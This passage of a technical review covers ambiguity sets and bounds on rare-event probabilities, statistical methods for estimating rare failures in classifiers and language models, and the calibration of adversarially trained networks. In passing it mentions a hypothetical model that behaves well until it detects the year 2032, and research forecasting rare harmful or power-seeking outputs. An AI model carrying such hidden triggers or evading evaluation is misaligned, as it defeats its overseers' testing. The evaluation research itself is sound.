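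The strength of the worst-case training also made little difference. In ensembles of five, raising the smallest share from 50% to 90% changed the AUROC by at most half a percentage point on each of five datasets. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because users don't have to tune the setting. But it also makes it unlikely that the assumed departures from the training data are the main source of the useful disagreement. However, when 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong, selecting high-loss examples worked better than selecting random ones, so the selection seems to contribute something.

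On tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those used for the training data, rejecting the most uncertain cases also gave a higher average accuracy with CreDRO than with an ordinary ensemble or an earlier credal method. So worst-case training can be part of a method that estimates uncertainty for each input. But the estimate still comes from disagreement between networks, which a single adversarially trained network can't provide. CreDRO also differs from adversarial training by reweighting training examples instead of perturbing them.

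### Reweighting examples and creating new ones

The difference between reweighting and perturbing also explains why the confidence-interval result doesn't carry over to adversarial training. The divergence sets of Duchi and colleagues contain only distributions over the sampled examples. If none of the photographs shows fog, none of these distributions includes fog, however large the radius. The usual sets based on Rényi divergence can bound the probability of rare events, but they also leave out events with zero probability under the reference distribution. Wasserstein sets do include new inputs, which Sinha and colleagues describe as allowing, in a sense, robustness to unseen data.

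Either kind of worst case can raise the error rate when the other does not. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 test images right, but an attacker can flip every answer. Reweighting the images cannot raise an error rate of zero, so the worst error rate over any divergence set is 0, while the worst error rate over the ε-ball is 100%. The brightness classifier described earlier, which is right 60% of the time and immune to small perturbations, is the opposite case. If it makes 40 mistakes on 100 images, the worst error rate over the ε-ball is still 40%, but the one-sided 95% confidence limit is about 48%. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) likewise finds that adversarial training is closely linked to Wasserstein sets but has no strong theoretical connection to divergence sets.

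The new inputs in the ε-ball are also very close to the old ones. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 does not turn a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat or a lorry into an unfamiliar input such as a house number. A set of distributions that limits the average distance could allow a small share of the probability to move that far. The moved examples would keep their labels, so some house numbers would be labelled as cats and others as lorries. Training on these contradictory examples could push the network towards low confidence on house numbers, which is desirable. With the limits in use, however, the adversarial loss never includes such inputs, so it does not directly constrain the network's confidence in them.

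## Bounding and estimating the probability of rare events

The choice of ambiguity set matters most when the answer depends on rare events, such as a failure that happens once in a million uses. The data contain few or no examples of such an event, so the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the fitted model, and a small error in that shape can change the estimate by a large factor.

Suppose loads on a part follow a normal distribution, and the part breaks when the load is more than five estimated standard deviations above average. If the estimate is correct, the probability of a break is about 0.3 in a million. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the breaking point is only about 4.5 true standard deviations above average, and the probability is 2.7 in a million, more than nine times as high. The same error would raise the probability of a load more than one estimated standard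 deviation above average only from 15.9% to 18.2%. Errors of this size are not unusual, since the standard error of a standard deviation estimated from 124 observations is about 6%.

### How far three ambiguity sets stretch the tail

Let P be the fitted model and Q an alternative. The likelihood ratio dQ/dP is how many times more likely an outcome is under Q than under P. Relative entropy, or KL divergence, is the average of ln(dQ/dP) under Q. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change that Duchi and colleagues used. A stricter set of alternatives caps the likelihood ratio, so that no outcome can be more than, say, twice as likely under Q as under P.

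Suppose an event has probability p under P and q under Q. The smallest change that achieves this scales all outcomes inside the event by one factor and all outcomes outside it by another. The two divergences are then

$$\text{relative entropy} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Solving for q gives the highest probability that each set allows:

| Ambiguity set | Event with p = 10% | One in a million | One in a trillion |
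|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy at most 0.074 | 23% | 0.9% | 0.35% |
| Chi-squared at most 0.1 | 19% | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| Likelihood ratio at most 2 | 20% | 2 in a million | 2 in a trillion |

The three sets give similar worst cases for an event with a probability of 10%, but for a one-in-a-million event, their worst cases differ by a factor of thousands. Relative entropy depends on the ratio q/p only through its logarithm, so an alternative can make a nearly impossible event 9,000 times more likely while keeping relative entropy small. With the relative-entropy set, making the event another million times rarer reduces the worst case by less than a factor of three. The worst case shrinks roughly with the square root of p under the chi-squared set, and in proportion to p under the cap.

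A relative-entropy ball is therefore too loose to be much use here. An engineer who hopes for one failure in a million learns little from a guarantee that the failure probability is at most 0.9%. The cap gives a far better guarantee, but to rely on it the engineer must be confident that the model is never wrong by more than a factor of two, even where there are almost no data.

### A bound that uses every moment

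Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, work with a family of divergences that connects all three sets. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

$$R_\alpha(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

As α approaches 1, R_α approaches relative entropy. At α = 2, it equals ½ ln(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, αR_α approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that Q makes many times more likely.

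Their main tool is a bound on the average of any non-negative quantity τ, which they extend from earlier work:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_Q[\tau] \;\le\; \inf_{c>1}\left\{\frac{1}{c}\ln \mathbb{E}_P[\tau^c] + \frac{1}{c-1}\,R_{c/(c-1)}(Q\|P)\right\}$$

The bound follows from Hölder's inequality. The average of τ under Q equals the average of τ × dQ/dP under P, and the inequality bounds the average of this product by multiplying a factor that depends on τ by one that depends on the likelihood ratio dQ/dP. Every c above 1 gives a valid bound, so one can use the c that gives the lowest one.

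For an event A, τ is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. With α = c/(c − 1), the bound becomes

$$Q(A) \;\le\; P(A)^{\,1-1/\alpha}\; e^{(\alpha-1)R_\alpha(Q\|P)}$$

When α is close to 1, the exponent on P(A) is close to 0, so the rarity of the event hardly affects the bound. At α = 2 the bound falls with the square root of P(A), and for very large α it falls almost in proportion to P(A). For the one-in-a-million event and a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, the bound at α = 2 is about 0.1%. The exact worst-case probability is 0.03%, so the bound can be somewhat loose, though Birrell and colleagues prove that it is exact for certain alternative distributions.

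The best order tends to rise as the event becomes rarer, so a set that is meant to cover events of any rarity has to limit the Rényi divergence at many orders. This is the same as controlling all the moments of the log-likelihood ratio, because

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)^{\alpha}\right] = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{(\alpha-1)\ln(dQ/dP)}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the moment generating function of ln(dQ/dP), so it depends on the mean, the variance and all higher moments. Relative entropy limits only the mean, which can stay small even when Q makes a few outcomes thousands of times more likely than P does.

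Relative entropy still gives the tighter bound for common events. The Rényi bound became tighter once events were rare enough, at a threshold that differed for each Rényi set Birrell and colleagues plotted. They recommend using the lower of the two bounds, since both take little computation.

### Choosing the shape of the tail

Few users could say what limit they want on the Rényi divergence at every order. Birrell and colleagues let them choose a curve instead:

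$$G(r) = P\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP} \ge r\right)$$

For each r, the curve gives the probability, under the fitted model, of an outcome that the alternative makes at least r times as likely. The curve determines the Rényi divergence at every order, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution Q whose divergences do not exceed those values. The more slowly the curve falls, the larger the errors the set allows in the tail.

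A power-law curve, for example, has the form

$$G(r) = \left(\frac{r}{r_0}\right)^{-1/(1-r_0)} \quad \text{for } r > r_0$$

and equals 1 below r₀, where r₀ is a number between 0 and 1. With r₀ = 0.70, an alternative with this curve makes about 3% of outcomes at least twice as likely, and about one in 7,000 at least ten times as likely. The choice of r₀ also limits the relative entropy to ln r₀ + 1/r₀ − 1, which is about 0.07.

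For a one-in-a-million event, the bound over this set is about 0.014%, compared with 0.9% for the relative-entropy ball of nearly the same radius. The assumption about the tail lowers the bound by a factor of more than 60. The power law's tail is heavy enough that it implies no limit at orders above 3.3, so the bound shrinks only about as fast as p to the power 0.7, which is faster than with the chi-squared set but slower than with the cap.

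A Rényi divergence depends only on how large the likelihood ratios are and how often they occur, so it can't show whether an error is in the left tail or the right. This limitation can matter in practice.

### Early failures in 124 batteries

Birrell and colleagues apply the method to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, measured in charge-discharge cycles. They estimate the expected failure rate, which is the average of 1/T for a lifetime of T cycles. A few batteries that fail very early can raise this average a lot, but the data contain hardly any such batteries.

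They fit a gamma distribution, with density proportional to $T^{a-1}e^{-T/b}$, because its parameter a controls the tail near zero. The best fit has a = 5.38 and b = 149, so the average of 1/T is 1/(b(a − 1)), or 0.00153 per cycle.

Relative entropy gives no finite bound on this rate because its formula depends on the average of $e^{c/T}$ for some positive $c$, and under a gamma distribution that average is infinite for every positive $c$. The Rényi bound uses only the average of a power of $1/T$, which is finite when the power is below 5.38.

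A power-law curve is a natural choice for the tail because the gamma density near zero behaves like a power of T. An alternative with more early failures would follow a lower power, so the likelihood ratios would have a power-law tail. To choose r₀, Birrell and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 124 lifetimes, smoothed each resample into a density and computed its relative entropy with respect to the gamma model. The average was 0.074, which corresponds to r₀ ≈ 0.70.

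The bound is lowest when c is close to 2. The square root of the average of 1/T² is then 0.001744, and the divergence term multiplies this by about 1.11, which gives 0.00194. The true failure rate is therefore at most 27% above the fitted one if the true distribution is in the set. The set includes distributions of many shapes, not just gamma distributions with other parameters.

Birrell and colleagues call the selection of the set "a modeling choice". A different set, based on comparing two normal distributions, gives almost the same bound of 0.00198, but this is only weak reassurance because its tail is also close to a power law. The size of the set is a bigger concern, since they estimated it from the same 124 lifetimes, which contain little information about early failures. They also acknowledge that no existing estimator of relative entropy seems to apply rigorously here. If early failures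 are much more common than the sample suggests, the true distribution may be outside the set, in which case the bound of 0.00194 is not guaranteed to hold.

*Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) limits the probabilities of common events with a divergence radius and puts explicit bounds on those of rare events. This avoids applying one radius to both, but someone still has to supply the bounds.

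### What a clean test record shows

A tester can run a trained model repeatedly on new inputs, but random testing is a slow way to establish that failures are rare. A model with failure probability p passes n independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 3/n. For example, a thousand consecutive passes are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

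*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need a failure rate below one in 100 million per mile, and by the 3/n rule it would have to drive 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident of this. Estimating a failure rate takes more samples than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples.

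The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the distribution the model will face in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that independence fails when a language model works through a long sequence of steps, because its memory and tool use link one step to the next.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

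Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. The tester oversamples the kinds of input likely to cause failures, then weights each result by the input's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose a driving agent crashes only on sharp bends, which occur on 1 in 10,000 tracks. A test on 1,000 random tracks would probably include no sharp bends, so a tester puts them on 500 of the 1,000 tracks and weights each result from those 500 by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the agent crashes on 100 of them, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000.

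It is hard to know which inputs to favour when the model almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues studied, among other simulations, a humanoid robot that had to stand without falling. After training for 300,000 episodes, the final agent fell about once in 110,000, which gave far too few falls to learn from. They therefore trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. With this predictor, finding a fall took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In simulated driving, finding a crash took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

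Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor to find failures and to estimate their frequency, but the two tasks require choosing starting positions differently. The fastest way to find a failure is to repeatedly test the starting position with the highest failure probability, but this doesn't measure how often the agent would start there. To estimate the overall failure rate with the least variance, the tester should sample each starting position in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

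The importance-sampling estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, but any single estimate can be far off. Suppose the driving agent also crashes on 1 in 100,000 ordinary tracks. The 500 ordinary tracks in the test will almost certainly include no such crash, so the estimate will stay at 2 in 100,000 when the true rate is 3 in 100,000. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to roughly 0.2%, which is far too high. This can happen whenever the predictor is trained on weaker agents and the final agent fails in new ways.

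Webb and colleagues (2019) instead applied adaptive multilevel splitting to image classifiers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain that the method scores each input by how close it comes to causing a failure. The tester might start with 1,000 random inputs, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and use the lowest of those scores as a threshold. The tester then copies and randomly alters the 100 inputs until there are again 1,000 above the threshold. Each repetition raises the threshold. If it takes six rounds to reach the failures and each round keeps a tenth of the inputs, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

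Splitting can estimate what share of the perturbations within a budget are damaging. Robust accuracy leaves this out, because an image counts against it if an attack finds a single damaging perturbation, whether such perturbations make up a tenth of the ε-ball or a trillionth. The share predicts how a model will handle random noise better than robust accuracy does, but it is much worse at predicting how the model will handle an attacker who follows the gradient.

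### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one, given random inputs such as strings of Python code. They used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the model about 4.3 billion times, while each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

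Two of the estimators used importance sampling, using gradients to find inputs that favoured the target token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), used only ordinary inputs. It recorded the network's internal activations on each input, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turns n real records into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of artificial records that would produce the target token.

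Both importance-sampling methods outperformed QLD, which outperformed naive sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider methods like QLD worth developing, because estimating an event's probability does not always require finding an example of it. They illustrate this with SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into one of 2²⁵⁶ outputs. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random.

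Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate of its failure rate is essentially adversarial training, because it involves finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. An estimate that needs no such inputs might let developers train against failures that no attack has found. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods that analyze the network's internals are more promising for such cases.

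Parulekar and Liu found two weaknesses in this work. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for this by using the true probabilities to fit an adjustment, but a developer wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. QLD avoids zeros, but its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, and it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

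Their method applies splitting to the activations instead of the text. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better because it erred toward overestimating. So there may be no single best estimator, even for the same model and event.

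These experiments used single tokens and models with at most four layers, but later work tests larger models on more realistic failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request when it samples its words at random. The open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To reduce the number of samples needed, the paper draws answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweights them. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

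Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that failures were heavily concentrated on particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Learning to sample such values more often reduced the number of model runs needed to estimate failure rates by a factor of up to 156. It also revealed differences that do not show up on ordinary benchmarks, such as failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate.

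The concentration is also relevant to epistemic uncertainty. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority vote over many samples was wrong, so the model was making the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. Disagreement between a model's own answers would probably be a poor sign of some of these errors. Their method also requires some failures, and they left out combinations of problem and model with too few failures to measure.

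### Extrapolating from the highest risk scores

If testing produces no failures, it may still show how close the model came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

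$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for many but not all distributions. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2, which corresponds to a 0.06% probability of misbehavior, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, or 1.1%. The threshold then rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast for one query in 100,000 is −0.5, or 19%. A model that nearly always behaved well on 1,000 queries could therefore face a query in a larger deployment that makes it misbehave about a fifth of the time.

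Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models of the time, covering requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and model choices such as seeking power. In the misuse cases, 86% of forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the usual alternative, fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, did worse and was too low 72% of the time.

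The extrapolation assumes that the trend in the highest test scores continues further into the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be too low when this assumption fails. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, and the highest test scores may not reflect the risk. A deployment with ten billion prompts will include about a hundred. In their tests on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven language models.

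Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the way the line is drawn, because no line can recover information that the test scores don't contain. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasts from the test set to the deployment. The model could become more predictable by becoming worse, so they let each risk score influence training only when this would lower the score.

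In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training directly against the worst-case risk lowered that risk about as much, but reduced the forecast error by a factor of less than 6. Making a model safer and making its failures easier to predict are evidently different goals, though one method can serve both.

### Which inputs count

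All of these estimates depend on the distribution of inputs, and changing it can change them a great deal. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random points in another model's internal representation of words, then use a form of splitting to estimate how often the tested model's response is extremely long or repetitive. The method uses only the tested model's responses, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the model that supplied the prompts. Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in everyday use.

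For everyday use, a developer can draw the inputs from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) runs a new model on a representative sample of them, uses the rate of misbehaviour as a forecast, and compares it with the rate observed after release. This solves much of the problem of unrepresentative inputs, but sample size is again a limit because direct counting gives little information about behaviours too rare to appear in the sample.

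An attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures, so neither kind of distribution describes an attacker's inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and note that real adversaries may adapt. If one prompt in a billion makes a model fail and an attacker can find it, the failure rate under attack may be close to 100%, even if the one-in-a-billion estimate was accurate. An attacker may also miss a behaviour that ordinary users trigger by accident, or find one that no ordinary user would ever trigger. So finding failures by attack can't replace estimating how often they occur.

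## Is the lower confidence accurate, or only lower?

A classifier's confidence is its estimate of the chance that its answer is right, and adversarial training usually lowers it. Researchers who think robust networks are better calibrated and those who think they are worse calibrated agree on this, but they disagree about whether the lower confidence matches how often the answers are right. On clean photographs it mostly doesn't, because robust networks' accuracy tends to be higher than their confidence.

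### Why a robust network might be under-confident

Ledda and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint later appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition*, derive the effect for a task with two classes, A and B. Let z be the true probability that an input belongs to class A, and let α be the probability that the network gives to A. If the training data contain this input many times, a share z of the copies have the label A, and the average loss in ordinary training is

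$$-z\ln\alpha-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

This is lowest at α = z, so an ideal network with ordinary training reports the true probability.

Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of the right class by β, the attack strength. When the label is A, the network's probability for A falls from α to α − β. When the label is B, its probability for B falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − β. The average loss becomes

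$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best prediction on the clean input:

$$\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}=\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74. Its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats.

The formula can also be written as α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½), so it multiplies each prediction's distance from one half by 1 − 2β (0.6 in the example). Label smoothing has the same effect on a two-class task if it spreads a share 2β of each target evenly over the classes. If β is the same for all inputs, adversarial training lowers confidence here without changing which inputs the network is more or less sure about.

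### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes unlimited data, so the labels at each input occur in their true proportions. More data would reveal nothing new, so there is no epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the true uncertainty is 0.33 nats, all of it aleatoric. The extra quarter of a nat is neither aleatoric nor epistemic. It lowers the worst-case loss but doesn't reflect gaps in what the network knows.

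In real training sets, however, a photograph usually appears once, with one label, so z is 1 in the loss. The second term then vanishes, and the first keeps falling until α reaches 1. The minimum is therefore at α = 1, not at the 0.8 that the formula gives for β = 0.2. So the derivation doesn't predict under-confidence on photographs with unambiguous labels. If it occurs there, it must have another cause, perhaps that the network can't fit all the photographs robustly at once.

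Holding β fixed is also a strong assumption, because β measures how far an attack moves the network's output and so depends on the weights. Training could reduce β instead of lowering confidence. For the brightness classifier described earlier, small perturbations don't change the output, so β is 0 and the formula gives α = z.

Whether robust training makes a network under-confident or over-confident depends on how the attack works. Suppose the attack shifts the log-odds, ln(α/(1 − α)), by 1 in either direction, instead of shifting the probability by a fixed amount. For z = 0.9, the worst-case loss is lowest at α ≈ 0.96, so the ideal robust network would be over-confident. But in a linear model, scaling up the weights to raise the log-odds also increases the attacker's shift in proportion, and the optimum drops back below 0.9. Under-confidence therefore seems more likely, but the proof doesn't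 establish it for real networks.

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, where any change to the weights that fixes one weakness exposes another. They describe the theory as a guide rather than a final account, which seems fair, and the measurements are better evidence than the theory.

### Measurements on clean photographs

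The usual ECE doesn't distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence, so Ledda and colleagues add up the gaps between accuracy and confidence without taking absolute values. Positive results mean under-confidence. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their tables follow this convention.) Apart from small rounding errors due to the bins, the sum equals accuracy minus average confidence. It may be near zero because over-confidence in some bins cancels under-confidence in others. A large positive or negative sum always means poor calibration, because the ECE is at least as large as the sum's absolute value.

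The tests covered 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks and eight robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench. On clean images, 14 of the CIFAR-10 networks were under-confident, with signed errors from 0.09 to 0.39. The ImageNet networks had signed errors from −0.01 to 0.19, and seven of the eight were positive. The table shows some of these networks, with the average confidence implied by their accuracy and signed error.

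| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Signed error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.09 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE | 93.7% | 64.2% | −0.01 | 95% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 76.2% | 56.2% | 0.19 | 57% |
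| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 26.2% | −0.01 | 57% |

The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 have similar clean and robust accuracy, but their average confidence differs by about 30 percentage points. The two ImageNet networks have the same average confidence, although one is about 20 percentage points more accurate. So confidence can't depend only on how hard the task is and how robust the network is, and details of the training method probably matter a lot.

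The under-confidence may arise because adversarial training fits a network's confidence to attacked images, where the network makes more mistakes. If so, average confidence on clean images should be close to robust accuracy. The two are within eight percentage points for eight of the 14 under-confident CIFAR-10 networks. For the other six, confidence is at least 13 points above robust accuracy, so this is at best part of the explanation.

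The only CIFAR-10 network that wasn't under-confident uses a neural ODE, a design that can make gradients misleading to an attacker. Ledda and colleagues mark its results under attack as potentially unreliable, so the good match between its confidence and accuracy on clean images is weak evidence that a truly robust network can avoid under-confidence.

These measurements include only robust networks. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, is the best source for a comparison with ordinary training. It reports a mean ECE of 21% on clean CIFAR-10 images for networks trained against ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Nearly all the robust networks were under-confident. The only over-confident one was trained with a method designed to maximise the distance to the class boundary instead of using a fixed perturbation budget.

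The worst ECE was 70%, for a network that classifies 85% of clean images correctly. Its average confidence must therefore be around 15%, barely above the 10% that a uniform guess gives each class. Adversarial training is probably not the main cause, because the network normalises its internal features and final-layer weights, and *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* found unusually low confidence in networks of this design even without adversarial training.

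### Opposite conclusions from one repository

Some researchers still describe robust models as well calibrated. For example, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) says its investigation confirms "the calibration ability of robust models", and uses this to justify training on softened labels. This seems to conflict with how under-confident RobustBench networks are.

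The answer depends partly on the measure. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* uses average confidence on wrong answers, which falls whenever a network becomes less confident about everything. Suppose two networks are each right 90% of the time, but one always reports 95% confidence and the other always reports 50%. The second scores much lower on this measure of over-confidence (0.50 against 0.95), but its ECE is 0.40, compared with 0.05 for the first.

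The paper's mean ECE of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks is implausible, since *RobustBench* reports only 0.04 for one such network. For robust networks, the two sources' means are close, at 0.19 and 0.21.

Whether robust training improves calibration also depends on the test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is only slightly over-confident on clean images, with an ECE of about 0.04. On corrupted images, its accuracy falls to about 75% and its ECE rises to about 0.17. Lowering every confidence by 10 percentage points would make the network more under-confident on clean images than it was over-confident before, but would remove more than half of the calibration error on corrupted images. Studies of the same networks can therefore find that robust training helps calibration on corrupted images and hurts it on clean ones.

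*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) fits this pattern, though it uses a different kind of robustness training. It trains guard models, which screen text for harmful content, to be robust to changes in wording. The original models tended to be over-confident, and the training improved their calibration at least as much as temperature scaling did. Lower confidence can improve calibration when a model starts out over-confident.

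The perturbation budget also differs. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, the ℓ∞ network with the improved ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was trained with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. A temperature chosen on clean images further improved its calibration on corrupted images. This suggests that the network was still over-confident on clean images, since raising its confidence would probably have worsened its calibration on corrupted ones. Some budget between 1/255 and 8/255 might give roughly the right confidence on clean images, but there is no reason to expect it to match the budget needed to resist a particular attacker.

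The same paper attributes the lower ECE at larger budgets to a classifier being perfectly calibrated when it gives every class the same probability. But that is true only if the classifier is no more accurate than chance. The network with 85% accuracy had an ECE of 70% because its confidence was close to that of a uniform guess while its accuracy was far above chance.

Adversarial training doesn't always improve calibration on corrupted images either. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ordinary network had an ECE of 10.0% on corrupted images. Training against ℓ∞-bounded perturbations raised it to 12.4%, while training against ℓ2-bounded ones lowered it slightly, to 9.4%. The three networks' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, so they can't explain much of the difference in ECE.

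### How much temperature scaling repairs

Under-confidence is easy to correct if it is the same everywhere, because temperature scaling with a temperature T below 1 raises all of a network's confidences at once. In *RobustBench*, the best T was below 1 for most robust networks. Rescaling greatly reduced the difference in ECE between robust and ordinary networks but didn't remove it.

One reason some error could remain is that no single temperature corrects every prediction in the two-class formula. The formula lowers a true probability of 0.9 to 0.74, and dividing the log-odds by T = 0.476 restores it to 0.9. The formula also lowers 0.7 to 0.62 and 0.99 to 0.79, but the same T turns these into 0.74, which is too high, and 0.94, which is still too low. In a real network, attack strength also varies between inputs, which no single temperature can correct.

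*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about classifiers in general. When some classes are much rarer than others, the largest calibration errors tend to occur at medium confidence, so the method uses different temperatures for different confidence levels. This might also suit robust networks, but the evidence for it comes from other classifiers.

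Networks trained against ℓ2-bounded perturbations were also mostly under-confident in *RobustBench*, and the ordinary network was usually better calibrated, with two exceptions. One robust network had an ECE of 1.41% before rescaling, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary network, but it was no longer better calibrated after rescaling. Another had a slightly lower ECE after rescaling, 1.00% against 1.11%, but that gap is too small to mean much. So adversarial training can leave a network well calibrated on clean images, but there is little sign that it improves calibration more than rescaling an ordinary network would.

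A temperature is also only right for the kind of data used to fit it. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), an adversarially trained network had an ECE of 1.1% on CIFAR-10 test images, but 24.2% when half the inputs were unfamiliar images with random labels. Another network, whose training also included unfamiliar images, had an ECE of 20.0% on the CIFAR-10 images and 6.6% on the mixture. Because the network that looks better calibrated depends on the test set, the paper recommends rescaling all networks on ordinary images before comparing their confidence.

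Correcting an under-confident network with a temperature below 1 also raises its confidence in wrong answers. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings, while the effect on ECE was mixed. The networks weren't adversarially trained, but most robust networks need the same kind of correction. Robust networks' low confidence on clean images may give some accidental protection when accuracy drops on new data, and rescaling would remove it.

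The alternative is to correct confidence during training, which *RobustBench* recommends exploring. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have rarely tried to correct under-confidence. Its method searches for inputs on which the network is under-confident and trains on them alongside ordinary adversarial examples. This addresses the right problem, since ordinary adversarial examples mainly expose over-confidence, and training on them alone does little to raise the network's confidence where it is too low.

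### When poor calibration looks like robustness

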